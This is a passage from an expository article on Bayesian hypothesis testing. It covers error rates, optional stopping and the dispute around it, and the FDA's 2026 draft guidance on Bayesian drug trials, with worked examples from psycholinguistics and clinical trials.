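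| Readers | FDR | TDR, effects near 23 ms | Power if the effect is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4% | 47% | 18% |
| 64 | 4% | 66% | 26% |
| 128 | 2% | 82% | 34% |
| 256 | 1% | 92% | 47% |

So four times as many readers would bring the TDR above 80%. If publication bias has doubled the estimated effect, however, even an experiment with 256 readers would miss the true effect more often than not. The values in the last column are particularly low because the analysis still uses the prior centred on 23 milliseconds, and an effect of 11 or 12 is about halfway between zero and 23.

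Schad and colleagues also looked at a larger experiment from 2020, with 181 readers. In 50 simulated repetitions, the Bayes factor always fell between 1.3 and 1.7, which they call quite stable. They add that the simulated data sets may have been very similar. This is probably the better explanation, because larger samples do not generally make Bayes factors more similar. In the test of a mean with a true effect of 0.5, 95% of Bayes factors range from about 0.9 to 320,000 with 50 measurements, and from about 50,000 to more than 10¹⁶ with 200. The spread is much wider with 200 measurements, but practically none of the results are misleading.

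### Ten experiments together

If an experiment of this size finds the effect less than half the time, similar experiments should give mixed results. Schad and colleagues compared ten data sets on agreement attraction, including the Spanish one. The experiments were in English or Spanish and measured reading times by self-paced reading or eye tracking. This time all the priors were centred on zero, again with a range of standard deviations.

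None of the ten gave strong evidence for an effect with any of these priors. The largest Bayes factor was a little above 3, and for several others the maximum across priors was between 1 and 3. With the widest prior (standard deviation 0.4), nine of the ten gave at least moderate evidence for the null, and two of those gave strong evidence. But an effect of 0.4 on the log scale is about 330 milliseconds, fifteen times the meta-analytic estimate. As in Simonsohn's examples, these results are evidence against large effects but provide little evidence about small ones.

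All ten estimates were in the expected direction, although none of the experiments gave a Bayes factor above the threshold of 10 for claiming a discovery. If there were no effect, each estimate would be equally likely to fall on either side of zero, like a coin toss. Ten tosses with the same result give a Bayes factor of 93 with the flat prior from the first coin example, so the directions alone are stronger evidence than any single experiment provides. A reader who only counted discovery claims would miss this and might conclude that agreement attraction does not exist.

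Schad and colleagues combined the experiments in a Bayesian meta-analysis. They first estimated the effect and its standard error in each experiment with a frequentist mixed model. In a second model, they treated the ten estimates as measurements of an average effect and let the true effect vary between experiments. The Bayes factor for an average effect was above 100, which counts as extreme evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

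An idealised example shows how ten weak results can combine into strong evidence. Suppose ten equally precise experiments share the same true effect, and each estimates it at 1.5 standard errors from zero. Even with the most favourable zero-centred normal prior, the Bayes factor of each experiment is only 1.2. The pooled estimate is 4.7 standard errors from zero, and its Bayes factor can reach almost 10,000. Variation between experiments would reduce the pooled Bayes factor.

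Researchers planning a single experiment can therefore tolerate a low TDR if every result is published and the results are combined later. A low TDR does harm when each team makes its own discovery claim, or when only the experiments that seem to work are published. Pooling cannot correct for selective publication. If experiments with estimates in the opposite direction were left unpublished, the ten matching signs and the Bayes factor above 100 both overstate the evidence.

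## Experiments that stop when the Bayes factor is large enough

With 32 readers, the Spanish experiment gave a Bayes factor of 6.5, too low for a claim at a threshold of 10. An obvious next step would be to test more readers and recalculate the Bayes factor. This is called optional stopping, because the researcher decides whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far.

In frequentist testing, optional stopping produces extra false positives unless the researcher corrects for it. *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) simulated tests that continued until p fell below 0.05 or there were 25 observations. When there was no effect, 11.5% of the tests ended with a significant result. Without the limit of 25, practically all of them would eventually have reached significance. Many Bayesians think that Bayes factors need no such correction, and psychologists have argued about this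 for more than a decade.

### Planning for a target Bayes factor

*Bayes factor design analysis* (Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers, 2018) introduced a method for planning experiments around the strength of evidence they are likely to produce. It covers three designs. In a fixed design, the researcher chooses the sample size in advance and estimates which Bayes factors to expect. In an open-ended design, the researcher collects data until the Bayes factor passes an upper threshold, which supports an effect, or a lower one, which supports the null. The third design adds a maximum sample size, so some experiments end without passing either threshold.

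In *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*, Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019) simulate sequential designs much as they do fixed ones, but let each simulated data set grow. A comparison of two groups might start with ten people per group. While the Bayes factor lies between the thresholds, the simulation adds one person to each group and recomputes it. The simulation records which threshold the Bayes factor eventually reaches and how many people that takes.

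In this literature, misleading evidence means a Bayes factor that reaches the wrong threshold. When there is no effect, the rate of misleading evidence is the false discovery rate (FDR). When there is an effect, one minus the true discovery rate (TDR) equals the rate of misleading evidence plus the proportion of experiments that end without reaching a threshold.

Misleading evidence mostly appears early, when samples are small and the Bayes factor fluctuates a lot, which is a reason to set a minimum sample size. Higher thresholds also reduce errors, but Stefan and colleagues found that error rates fell rapidly as symmetric thresholds rose from 3 to about 10 and only slightly above that.

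Average sample sizes can make an open-ended design look better than it is. In the tutorial's simulations with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, thresholds of 6 and 1/6 and the default prior, half of the experiments ended with 76 people per group or fewer, and 80% with 235 or fewer. By a normal approximation, a fixed design would need about 670 per group for an 80% chance of a Bayes factor above 6. The comparison is unfair because, with an effect this small, the Bayes factor often reaches the wrong threshold, 1/6, and the short experiments include these errors.

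### A t-test with at most 100 people per group

An example from Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers gives a fairer comparison. The researcher expects two groups to differ by about half a standard deviation and expresses the uncertainty about this difference as the design prior N(0.5, 0.1²). The analysis prior is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) with a scale of 0.707. The researcher first computes the Bayes factor at 40 people per group, recomputes it after each additional pair of participants, one per group, and stops at 100 per group at the latest.

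A claim of an effect requires a Bayes factor of 30 to 1, but a conclusion in favour of the null requires only 6 to 1, because evidence for a true null accumulates more slowly. The sequential figures in the table come from *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (Pawel and Held, 2026), which recalculates the example. The fixed-design figures use a normal approximation.

| | Fixed: 100 per group | Sequential: 40 to 100 per group |
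|---|---|---|
| No effect: claims an effect (FDR) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| No effect: supports the null | 54% | 71% |
| No effect: average size of each group | 100 | 66 |
| Effect near 0.5: claims an effect (TDR) | 63% | 70% |
| Effect near 0.5: supports the null | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Effect near 0.5: average size of each group | 100 | 69 |

The sequential design detects more of the real effects with about a third fewer people. Its TDR is higher because the Bayes factor sometimes passes 30 and would have dropped back below that by the hundredth pair. A fixed design would need about 115 people per group to reach the same TDR of 70%. But both kinds of misleading evidence are several times as common in the sequential design, although still rare. At even prior odds, 0.7% of the claims would be false.

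About 28% of the sequential experiments reach a sample size of 100 per group without a conclusion, both when there is an effect and when there isn't. Most missed discoveries are therefore inconclusive results rather than wrong conclusions.

### Calculating the rates without simulation

Simulating this design took about 20 minutes on Pawel and Held's computer, while their method took a few seconds. The results were nearly the same. For example, the TDR was 70.6% by simulation and 70.3% by their method.

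The method converts the Bayes factor thresholds into cut-offs for z at each look, as in the fixed-sample formulas. The values of z at successive looks approximately follow a joint normal distribution. They are correlated because later looks include the earlier data. For a given true effect, the correlation between an earlier look at n₁ measurements and a later one at n₂ is √(n₁/n₂). The probability of stopping at a particular look is the probability that z stays between the cut-offs at all earlier looks and then crosses one of them at that look, which software can calculate by numerical integration.

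For example, in the test of a mean with τ = 0.5 and k = 10, suppose the researcher looks at the data after 25 measurements, stops if the Bayes factor exceeds 10, and otherwise continues to 50. The cut-offs are 2.76 at the first look and 2.79 at the second.

- Without an effect, |z| exceeds 2.76 at the first look with probability 0.57%. It passes only the second cut-off with probability 0.41%. The FDR is the sum, 0.98%.
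- With effects from the prior, the two probabilities are 30.5% and 15.4%, so the TDR is 46%.

The expected sample size weights each possible size by the probability of stopping there. With effects from the prior, it is

0.305 × 25 + 0.695 × 50 ≈ 42

When there is an effect, one early look saves about eight measurements on average. It nearly doubles the FDR, from 0.53%, but hardly changes the TDR.

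Pawel and Held also applied the method to a trial of ropeginterferon alfa-2b, a drug for the blood disease polycythaemia vera. The investigators planned looks at 25, 50 and 75 patients per group and hoped to triple the odds of a good response. The Bayes factor comparing this effect with no effect was 9.2 at the first look and 27.9 at the second. A threshold of 10 would therefore have stopped the trial at the second look, which is when the investigators stopped it using frequentist limits. With thresholds of 10 and 1/10, the planned design had an 80% to 90% chance of reaching the right conclusion, whichever hypothesis was true. Raising this to 90% or more would have taken up to 102 patients per group.

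More looks at the data reduced the expected number of patients. But when the maximum sample size exceeded about 110 patients per group, additional looks lowered the chance of a correct result, because the Bayes factor had more opportunities to reach the wrong threshold first. The rate of misleading evidence still stayed below 5% in every design examined.

Another example is a reanalysis of an experiment that tested a weight-loss drug on 32 rats. Stopping once the evidence reached ten to one would have spared 11 of them. Nobody had recorded the order of the measurements, so the reanalysis used 1,000 random orders. For the lowest dose, the same measurements could lead to opposite conclusions depending on their order: 89.5% of the orders indicated no effect and 10.5% indicated that the drug worked.

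The method needs Bayes factors that depend on the data only through z or a similar statistic, and samples large enough for the normal approximation. Multilevel models like the one for the Spanish experiment still generally require simulation.

### Why repeated looks produce few false claims

For a single look, the FDR cannot exceed TDR/k. The same proof works for the data sets in which the Bayes factor exceeds k for the first time at measurement n, and it gives

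P(first exceeds k at n | H1) ≥ k · P(first exceeds k at n | H0)

An experiment can exceed k for the first time only once, so the probabilities for different values of n can simply be added together:

P(ever exceeds k | H1) ≥ k · P(ever exceeds k | H0)

The left side is at most 1, so if the null is true, the probability that the Bayes factor ever exceeds k is at most 1/k. This holds even if the researcher checks the Bayes factor after every measurement and sets no limit on the number of measurements.

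Schultzberg and Frånberg derive the same limit from an inequality that Ville published in 1939. When the null is true, the Bayes factor behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. After nine heads in ten tosses, for example, the coin's Bayes factor is 9.3. Another head would raise it to 15.5, and a tail would lower it to 3.1. A fair coin is equally likely to land either way, so the average Bayes factor after the next toss is still 9.3. A gambler who starts with one pound and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching ten pounds.

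The table shows how close the test of a mean comes to the limit when the researcher stops only to make a claim. The last two rows are approximations.

| When the researcher looks (k = 10) | FDR | TDR |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after 50 measurements | 0.5% | 45% |
| After 25 and 50 | 1.0% | 46% |
| After every measurement, up to 50 | 3–4% | about 50% |
| After every measurement, without a maximum | about 8% | 100% |

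Looking after every measurement makes false claims about seven times as common, even though the sample never exceeds 50. The FDR is far below the 10% limit with one look, but fairly close to it in an experiment with no maximum sample size. It stays slightly below the limit because the Bayes factor is usually above 10, rather than exactly 10, when the experiment stops. The TDR reaches 100% because any effect, however small, can be detected with enough data.

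### When the limit fails

The proof compares two fixed probability distributions for the data, so the limit applies only if the null data come from the distribution in the denominator.

When a null model has unknown quantities, it averages over them, and the limit applies to that average. In the physicist's example, suppose the detector's true background is 2 and there is no signal. As measurements accumulate, their average approaches 2 and the Bayes factor settles at about 400 in favour of a signal, so a false claim at k = 10 is certain. The average FDR still stays within the limit, because such a background is extremely unlikely under the prior.

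Some unknown quantities, such as the standard deviation σ in a t-test, cause no problems under optional stopping. The usual prior on σ is proportional to 1/σ and is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. But multiplying all the measurements by a constant does not change the resulting Bayes factor, so its distribution under the null is the same for every σ. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) put such priors in a separate, harmless category called Type 0.

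Stopping in this way is more of a problem when the null is directional. Suppose H0 says that the effect is zero or negative, H1 says that it is positive, and the prior is symmetric around zero. A Bayes factor above 19 then means a posterior probability above 95% that the effect is positive. If the effect is exactly zero, a researcher who keeps collecting data is certain to reach this level eventually. Pawel and Held note that this is traditionally called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The limit holds on average over the negative effects in the null, but not when the effect is exactly zero. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that stopping at a posterior probability of 95% under a flat prior is identical to uncorrected peeking in a frequentist test.

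The prior under H1 must also stay the same throughout the experiment. Suppose that in the test of a mean the software sets the prior variance to 12.5/n. This gives the familiar τ = 0.5 at 50 measurements, but the prior narrows as the sample grows, and the cut-off for z stays at 2.79 at every sample size. The rule looks acceptable at any single sample size, but without a maximum sample size its FDR is 100%, because random fluctuations will eventually exceed the cut-off.

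A correctly calculated Bayes factor can still mislead if the null is slightly false for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a measuring device adds 0.01 standard deviations to every measurement. With τ = 0.5, the expected z passes the cut-off for a Bayes factor of 10 at around 150,000 measurements. Few psychology experiments collect that many, but an online product test with millions of users easily could. If sampling has no upper limit, the bias will eventually push the Bayes factor past the cut-off, and the researcher may mistake it for the effect.

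### The dispute over optional stopping

Rouder replied to two critical papers. Yu and colleagues had found that optional stopping distorts the distribution of Bayes factors. Sanborn and Hills had shown that the choice of stopping rule can greatly increase a researcher's chance of finding evidence in the desired direction. Rouder agreed that the distributions change but argued that this does not affect what a Bayes factor means. Among experiments with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null, the null should be true 3.5 times as often as the alternative.

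To check this, Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments without an effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4, each with ten observations. Odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null occurred in 3,072 experiments without an effect and 858 with one, a ratio of 3.6. Rouder then let each experiment continue until it reached ten-to-one odds or 25 observations, and the odds still matched the observed ratios. They also matched when the effects came from a normal prior, and when the experiments stopped because of a p-value.

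This has to happen because the stopping rule depends only on the data. For any given sequence of measurements, the decision to stop or continue is the same whichever hypothesis is true, so the rule contributes the same factor to both marginal likelihoods, and that factor cancels out of their ratio.

The critics' results are also correct. When researchers check the Bayes factor after every measurement, the FDR in the test of a mean rises from 0.5% to 3 or 4%, yet a Bayes factor of 10 still gives posterior odds of ten to one if the prior odds are even. Both results hold because the FDR averages over all the data sets that the null could produce, while Rouder's check selects experiments with the same Bayes factor and averages over the hypotheses and effect sizes that could have produced them.

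Rouder's average depends on drawing the effects from the analysis prior, and de Heide and Grünwald ask what happens when they come from another distribution. In the test of a mean with a fixed sample of 50, a Bayes factor of 10 is 10 times as common with effects drawn from the prior as with no effect. This ratio is an average over the prior. It falls to 2.9 if every real effect is 0.1 and rises to 19 if every real effect is 0.5.

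Optional stopping can make this mismatch worse. With a single check after 50 measurements, a claim is 3.6 times as likely when the effect is 0.1 as when there is none. Checking after every measurement reduces this ratio to about 2, because many of the claims then come from early fluctuations that depend little on such a small effect.

The argument is partly about whether anyone believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald say that a prior represents someone's beliefs only if that person would accept the bets it implies. The default Cauchy prior gives even odds that a real effect is larger than 0.7 standard deviations, and few psychologists would take that bet about a typical experiment. They use the prior because it is convenient, so Rouder's simulation describes a population of effects that few of them expect. The simulation is impossible with an improper prior, because one cannot draw parameters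 from it, but mathematicians have proved that a form of calibration can still hold.

De Heide and Grünwald's strongest objection concerns priors that depend on the design of the experiment, like the one with variance 12.5/n. With such priors even the cancellation argument fails, since the same data can give different Bayes factors under different plans. R-bloggers' *Optional stopping with Bayes factors* (2021) separates two claims that people often confuse in this debate. The first, that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, holds for any proper prior chosen in advance. The second, that the posterior odds match long-run frequencies, also requires the prior to describe the effects that actually occur.

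Rouder's title says that optional stopping is "No problem for Bayesians". This is true for people who believe their priors. For users of default priors, the 1/k limit may be a better defence, since it holds for any proper prior on the effect if the null itself is right. But the limit applies only to false claims of an effect, not to wrongly accepting the null when the effect is smaller than the prior suggests.

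### Do error rates matter once the data are in?

Suppose two people each toss a coin ten times and get nine heads followed by a tail. One planned ten tosses, and the other planned to stop at the first tail. The Bayes factor with the flat prior is 9.3 for both. The one-sided p-value is 1.1% for the first person, the probability that a fair coin gives at least nine heads in ten tosses, and 0.2% for the second, the probability that it gives at least nine heads before the first tail.

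According to the likelihood principle, both people have the same evidence, because the likelihood as a function of the coin's bias is the same for both. The p-values differ only because the two plans allowed different results that did not happen. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), quoted by Rouder, wrote that stopping rules "are irrelevant to data interpretation" and that researchers may collect data until they run out of time, money or patience.

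On this view, the FDR and TDR are for planning. Before the experiment, nobody knows what the data will be, so it makes sense to average over the possibilities and choose a design that will probably be informative. Afterwards, the data are known, but the average still includes thousands of data sets that did not occur. For the same reason, a low TDR did not in itself weaken the Bayes factor of 6.5 in the Spanish experiment.

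Frequentists reply that the reader has to judge the method as well as the data. A reader who does not share the researcher's prior cannot adopt the posterior odds as they stand, but can still ask how often the method would mislead if there were no effect, or if the effect were 0.1. Schultzberg and Frånberg argue similarly that in commercial testing the likelihood principle guarantees coherent beliefs, but a company that launches every apparent winner also needs to know how many useless changes it will launch. Pawel and Held accept that regulators may demand a conventional type I error rate, which their method provides by fixing the design prior at zero.

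The likelihood principle is more convincing in the coin example, where both people report every toss and a reader can recompute the Bayes factor with another prior. Knowing that one of them planned to stop at the first tail would not help that reader. The frequentist reply is stronger when a reader has only a summary such as "BF10 > 10" from a default analysis. The reader then cannot substitute a more plausible prior, and the error rates at a few realistic effect sizes show how far to trust the reported result.

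The stopping rule also affects estimates. In the test of a mean, an experiment that stops after ten measurements with a Bayes factor above 10 must have a sample mean of at least 0.91 in absolute value, however small the true effect is. The prior N(0, 0.5²) shrinks an estimate of 0.91 to 0.65, which is the right correction if the prior is right. But an estimate of 0.65 is still far too large if typical effects are closer to 0.2.

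The cancellation argument depends on the researcher reporting all the data. If someone runs five experiments, stops each at a convenient moment and publishes only the one with a Bayes factor above 10, the published Bayes factor leaves out the evidence from the other four. Multiplying the five Bayes factors would not give quite the right result, because each is calculated with the original prior. The correct method is to update the prior on the effect after each experiment or to analyse all five together.

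## Bayesian drug trials and the FDA's 2026 draft guidance

The researchers in the earlier cases could choose their own thresholds or leave the decision to their readers. A drug regulator, however, must approve or refuse a drug, and companies need to know in advance what a trial must show. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out what it expects when a trial's main analysis is Bayesian, including which error rates a company should report.

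The FDA published this guidance in January 2026 as a draft for comment, and its recommendations are not binding. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still described it as a draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The FDA almost always wants a conventional trial to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug. The draft guidance leaves room for Bayesian trials that exceed this limit, and statisticians disagree about whether it should.

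### A posterior probability as a test

Bayesian trials usually decide by posterior probability instead of a Bayes factor. The FDA writes the typical criterion for success as

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability.

Suppose a trial gives a new blood pressure drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg between patients, the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.41 mmHg. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true effect is a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with the same standard error. The probability of a benefit is then Φ(z), where z is the estimated reduction divided by its standard error. This probability exceeds 0.975 when z exceeds 1.96, which means an estimated reduction of more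 than 2.77 mmHg. A drug with no effect produces such an estimate 2.5% of the time, so requiring a posterior probability above 0.975 is the same rule as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, show that with a flat prior the posterior probability of a benefit always equals one minus the one-sided p-value.

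The criterion is also a Bayes factor threshold, with "the drug helps" as H1 and "the drug does nothing or harms" as H0. If the prior treats benefit and harm as equally likely, a posterior probability of 0.975 corresponds to k = 39, and simulation gives the error rates as before.

A z of 1.96 gives a Bayes factor of 39 here but gave only 1.6 in the test of a mean with 50 measurements, because that test compared an effect with exactly zero, while this one compares benefits with harms. Data can make a benefit far more probable than a harm while hardly distinguishing a benefit from no effect.

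### Adding an earlier trial to the prior

Suppose an earlier trial of the same drug, with 50 patients per group, found a reduction of 3 mmHg with a standard error of 2 mmHg. This gives a z of 1.5, which is encouraging but not significant. A company could use this result as the prior for the new trial, N(3, 2²), which statisticians call borrowing.

The posterior then combines both trials, weighted by their sizes. Let m be the earlier estimate, s the standard error of the new trial, and r the number of earlier patients as a fraction of the new ones. The new trial succeeds if its own z exceeds

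cut-off = 1.96·√(1 + r) − r·m/s

The first term grows with r because the combined data must reach a higher total to be convincing. The second term is the earlier trial's contribution to that total, which lowers the cut-off. Here r is 0.5 and the cut-off falls to 1.34.

| Prior for the new trial | Cut-off for z | Type I error rate | Power at 3 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.96 | 2.5% | 56% |
| Earlier trial at half weight | 1.66 | 4.8% | 68% |
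| Earlier trial at full weight | 1.34 | 9.0% | 78% |
| Earlier trial with 100 per group instead of 50 | 0.65 | 26% | 93% |
| Earlier trial that found no effect, 50 per group | 2.40 | 0.8% | 39% |

The last row shows that borrowing can also make a trial stricter. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) reports the same pattern, with optimistic priors raising both power and the type I error rate and pessimistic priors lowering both. It attributes the higher type I error rate to a conflict between the prior and the null, since the rate is calculated assuming no effect while the prior favors one.

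In the fourth row, the earlier trial alone gives a 98.3% probability of a benefit, so the drug would meet the criterion before the new trial had enrolled anyone. The FDA warns that this can happen in children's trials that borrow from adult ones, and says companies will often need to discount the adult results.

Suppose the regulator allows the company to borrow from the earlier trial but insists on a type I error rate of 2.5%. The company must then raise the required posterior probability until the cut-off for z is back at 1.96. With the earlier trial at full weight, the required probability is 99.3%. But requiring z to exceed 1.96 is the same rule as with the flat prior, so the power is again 56% and the earlier trial has no effect on the decision.

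The 9.0% applies only to an ineffective drug whose earlier trial happened to find a reduction of 3 mmHg, and 6.7% of ineffective drugs would do that well or better. If someone repeated both trials many times with an ineffective drug and always pooled them, the pooled result would pass 2.5% of the time. The frequentist guarantee covers repetitions of both trials together, as with the physicist's control measurement. It fails if the company picks the most favourable of several earlier trials, or if the earlier patients differed from the new ones.

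### What the draft guidance allows

The draft accepts a type I error limit for Bayesian trials in some situations. According to the FDA, this may suit trials with a flat or vague prior and trials that use Bayesian calculations only to manage a complicated design. The company sets a to zero, or to the permitted margin if the aim is to show that the drug is not much worse than an existing one, and then finds the c that keeps the error rate at 2.5%. In simple cases, a formula gives c. Otherwise, the company simulates many trials of an ineffective drug and raises c until no more than 2.5% of them succeed.

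For other Bayesian trials, the agency writes that the usual criterion "may not be applicable or appropriate", and gives borrowing as an example. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the posterior probability can be interpreted directly. A 98% probability of a benefit leaves a 2% probability of none, and the regulator asks whether 2% is low enough for the disease in question. The draft also permits criteria that minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. The losses can account for side effects, the seriousness of the disease and whether patients have other treatments. The draft does not suggest any numbers.

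When the company and the FDA agree to drop the type I error limit, other rates replace it. One is Bayesian power, the probability of success averaged over a prior. Another is the probability of a correct decision, which is the share of successful trials in which the drug works. The FDA notes that a false positive in the Bayesian sense is conditional on a positive conclusion, so in the terms used here, the Bayesian false positive rate is the proportion of claims that are false.

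The agency asks companies to try several design priors, including pessimistic ones. The blood pressure trial shows why when its analysis gives the earlier trial full weight. If effects really follow the prior N(3, 2²), Bayesian power is 67% and only 0.4% of successes are false. A more sceptical reviewer might still think, after seeing the earlier trial, that the drug has a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 50% chance of lowering blood pressure by 3 mmHg. Under this reviewer's prior, 10% of successes would be false, compared with 4% if the company had analysed the trial with a flat prior.

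Some statisticians have proposed measuring how much a trial borrows by the rise in its type I error rate. The FDA recommends against this and calls it philosophically inconsistent to judge a prior based on an expected effect by what happens without one. That reason is weak, because a regulator may well want to know what happens if the prior is wrong, and the FDA itself asks elsewhere in the draft for simulations across a broad range of effects, including no effect in the target population. Its better reason is that some methods borrow less when the new data disagree with the old, so a single error rate does not describe their influence.

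Under the draft guidance, a company that relies on simulation should submit a full report with its code. The scenarios should be pre-specified, comprehensive and plausible, and the company should compare complex designs with simpler ones. For calibrated trials, the scenarios should also cover quantities other than the treatment effect, such as the recovery rate of untreated patients. If the software approximates the posterior by random sampling, the company should also provide evidence that the sampling is reliable.

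These requests address a gap. Massonnaud and colleagues cite a review of 58 Bayesian platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol, and only two had published the code needed to reproduce their simulations. Computing time is another obstacle, because every candidate threshold may need its own simulation. To avoid this, He and colleagues simulate the trials once, store the posterior probabilities at every possible analysis and test thresholds against the stored values. For a redesign of the ADRENAL trial, this was at least 3,700 times as fast as one existing program and about 7 to 16 times as fast as another.

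Borrowing helped Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, get approved in 2022. The Bayesian analysis combined its main trial with an earlier one. The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be especially valuable for rare diseases and childhood diseases, where there are few patients to recruit.

### Averaging the type I error rate

A company can also borrow earlier data on patients who received the standard treatment, which lets it recruit fewer controls. But if today's controls do better than the earlier ones did, the old data pull down the estimate for the control group and make the new drug look better than it is.

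The type I error rate then depends on how far the true control response differs from the earlier one. Best and colleagues proposed averaging it over a design prior for the control response:

average type I error = ∫ α(t) Π(t) dt

Here t is the true control response, α(t) is the probability that an ineffective drug passes when the control response is t, and Π(t) is the design prior. The treatment effect stays at zero throughout. The choice between a worst case and an average is the same one the physicist faces, with the control response in place of the background.

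*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* calculates both for a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients and 50 controls. Success requires a 95% probability of a benefit. The analysis also uses data from earlier controls, which carry as much information as 100 patients. Its robust mixture prior combines a narrow distribution based on the earlier controls with a much wider one. If the new controls differ from the earlier ones, the weight shifts towards the wide distribution and the analysis relies less on the earlier data.

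Without borrowing, the trial has a type I error rate of 5% and a power of 60%. The first two rows below show two versions of the mixture. The design priors are the historical distribution of the control response and an almost flat distribution.

| Wide part of the prior | Power if old and new controls match | Highest type I error | Average, historical design prior | Average, flat design prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
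| As informative as one patient, weight 50% | 80% | 17% | 3.9% | 30% |
| Almost flat, weight 89% | 80% | 17% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| No borrowing | 60% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

(The highest rate is for differences of up to five standard deviations between old and new controls.)

Here, borrowing can raise power from 60% to 80% without raising the type I error rate, which was impossible in the blood pressure example. Old controls make the comparison more precise if they resemble the new ones, but they provide no evidence of their own that the drug works. The differences between old and new controls for which the trial has both higher power and a type I error rate below 5% span only about 0.2 standard deviations.

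The historical average of 3.9% assumes that the old controls are relevant, so it will not reassure anyone who doubts that. The flat average gives most of its weight to enormous differences. Its 30% for the first mixture comes largely from gaps such as 50 standard deviations, where the type I error rate reaches 99%, but no real trial would have such a gap. The second mixture fixes this problem, but its error rate still peaks at 17%, at differences that could plausibly occur. A regulator would learn more from a graph of the error rate against the difference than from any of the averages.

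Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, describe a drug trial that needs about 190 patients per group for 90% power to detect a reduction of 5 mmHg. Earlier data suggest that the effect is more likely to be around 10 mmHg, which they represent with the prior N(10, 5²). They argue that averaging power over this prior allows a smaller trial. If the final analysis is still the conventional test, however, an average power of 90% takes 164 patients per group, because the prior gives about a one in six chance that the effect is below 5 mmHg. A trial that also used the prior in the analysis would need far fewer patients, but this prior already gives a 97.7% probability of a benefit before the trial begins.

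### Checking the data along the way

Many trials analyse their data several times and stop early if the result is clear. Sokolova and colleagues report that Bayesian monitoring ended enrolment in the cancer trial CALGB 49907 at 633 patients instead of 1,800. The statistician Donald Berry wrote in 1993 that there is "no penalty for continual data analysis" in a Bayesian trial. In July 2026, Massonnaud and colleagues tested how repeated analysis affects both kinds of error rate.

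Each simulated trial had up to 500 normally distributed measurements and between 1 and 500 equally spaced analyses. A trial stopped and counted as showing a benefit as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95%. The analysis prior was normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation chosen by a hypothetical investigator. A hypothetical reviewer had a separate design prior. For the frequentist rates, the true effect was either zero or 0.11 standard deviations.

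| Number of analyses | Type I error | Power | Odds that a claim is right, both priors 0.25 | Odds that a claim is right, investigator 10, reviewer 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 332 | 19 |
| 5 | 13% | 86% | 82 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 21% | 89% | 41 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 31% | 92% | 27 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 40% | 93% | 22 | 2.2 |

(The type I error and power are for an almost flat analysis prior, with a standard deviation of 10. The headings of the last two columns give the standard deviations of the priors.)

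The frequentist columns show the familiar effect of repeated looks. More surprisingly, the odds in the fourth column fall from 332 to 22 even though the investigator and reviewer agree on the prior. Massonnaud and colleagues conclude that repeated analyses affect Bayesian trials no less than frequentist ones.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Each claim requires a posterior probability of at least 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, so the average odds cannot fall below 19 when the two priors agree, and they don't for any of the matching priors in the study. A trial with one analysis often ends with far stronger evidence than the threshold requires, while a trial with constant monitoring stops just after reaching it. Repeated analyses therefore lower the average odds, but not below 19. In this sense, Rouder was right in the dispute over optional stopping.

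The last column shows the danger. An investigator with an almost flat prior treats enormous effects as normal. A reviewer who expects tiny effects would give a claim from a trial with 500 analyses odds of only 2.2 to 1 of being true, and so would expect 31% of such claims to be false.

Constant checking also makes the reported posterior less informative. If a trial stops as soon as the probability of a benefit passes 95%, the final probability will be just above 95% almost regardless of how well the drug works. A regulator who wants a probability of 99%, or evidence that the benefit is large enough to matter, will find the result inconclusive.

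Massonnaud and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds. With ten analyses and an almost flat prior, requiring a probability of 98.8% brings the type I error rate back to 5%. Keeping the power at 80% raises the maximum sample from 500 to 669, but a trial of an effective drug needs only 393 measurements on average. Doing more than ten analyses doesn't reduce that average further.

They also tried fixing the Bayesian rates instead, so that 5% of drugs without a benefit and 80% of drugs with one would pass, averaged over a prior with a standard deviation of 0.25. For a single analysis, this took only 121 measurements and a posterior probability threshold of 70%. The threshold can be this low because most drugs without a benefit under this prior are clearly harmful and almost never pass, so the average stays at 5% even if many drugs with effects near zero pass. A drug with an effect of exactly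 zero would pass this trial 29% of the time, though an investigator could truthfully report an average error rate of 5%.

### For and against a strict limit

One reason for a strict limit on the type I error rate is that the company chooses the prior, profits from approval, and knows more about its earlier studies than the regulator does. If its prior is too optimistic, patients will take drugs that do not work. Massonnaud and colleagues describe the null hypothesis as the most sceptical prior and the only one on which everyone can agree. In their trials without borrowing, drugs with a negative effect pass less often than drugs with no effect. The average rate at which these two groups of drugs pass therefore cannot exceed the type I error rate, whatever prior a reviewer holds.

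Limiting the type I error rate does not limit the share of approved drugs that are useless, because that share also depends on how many of the tested drugs work.

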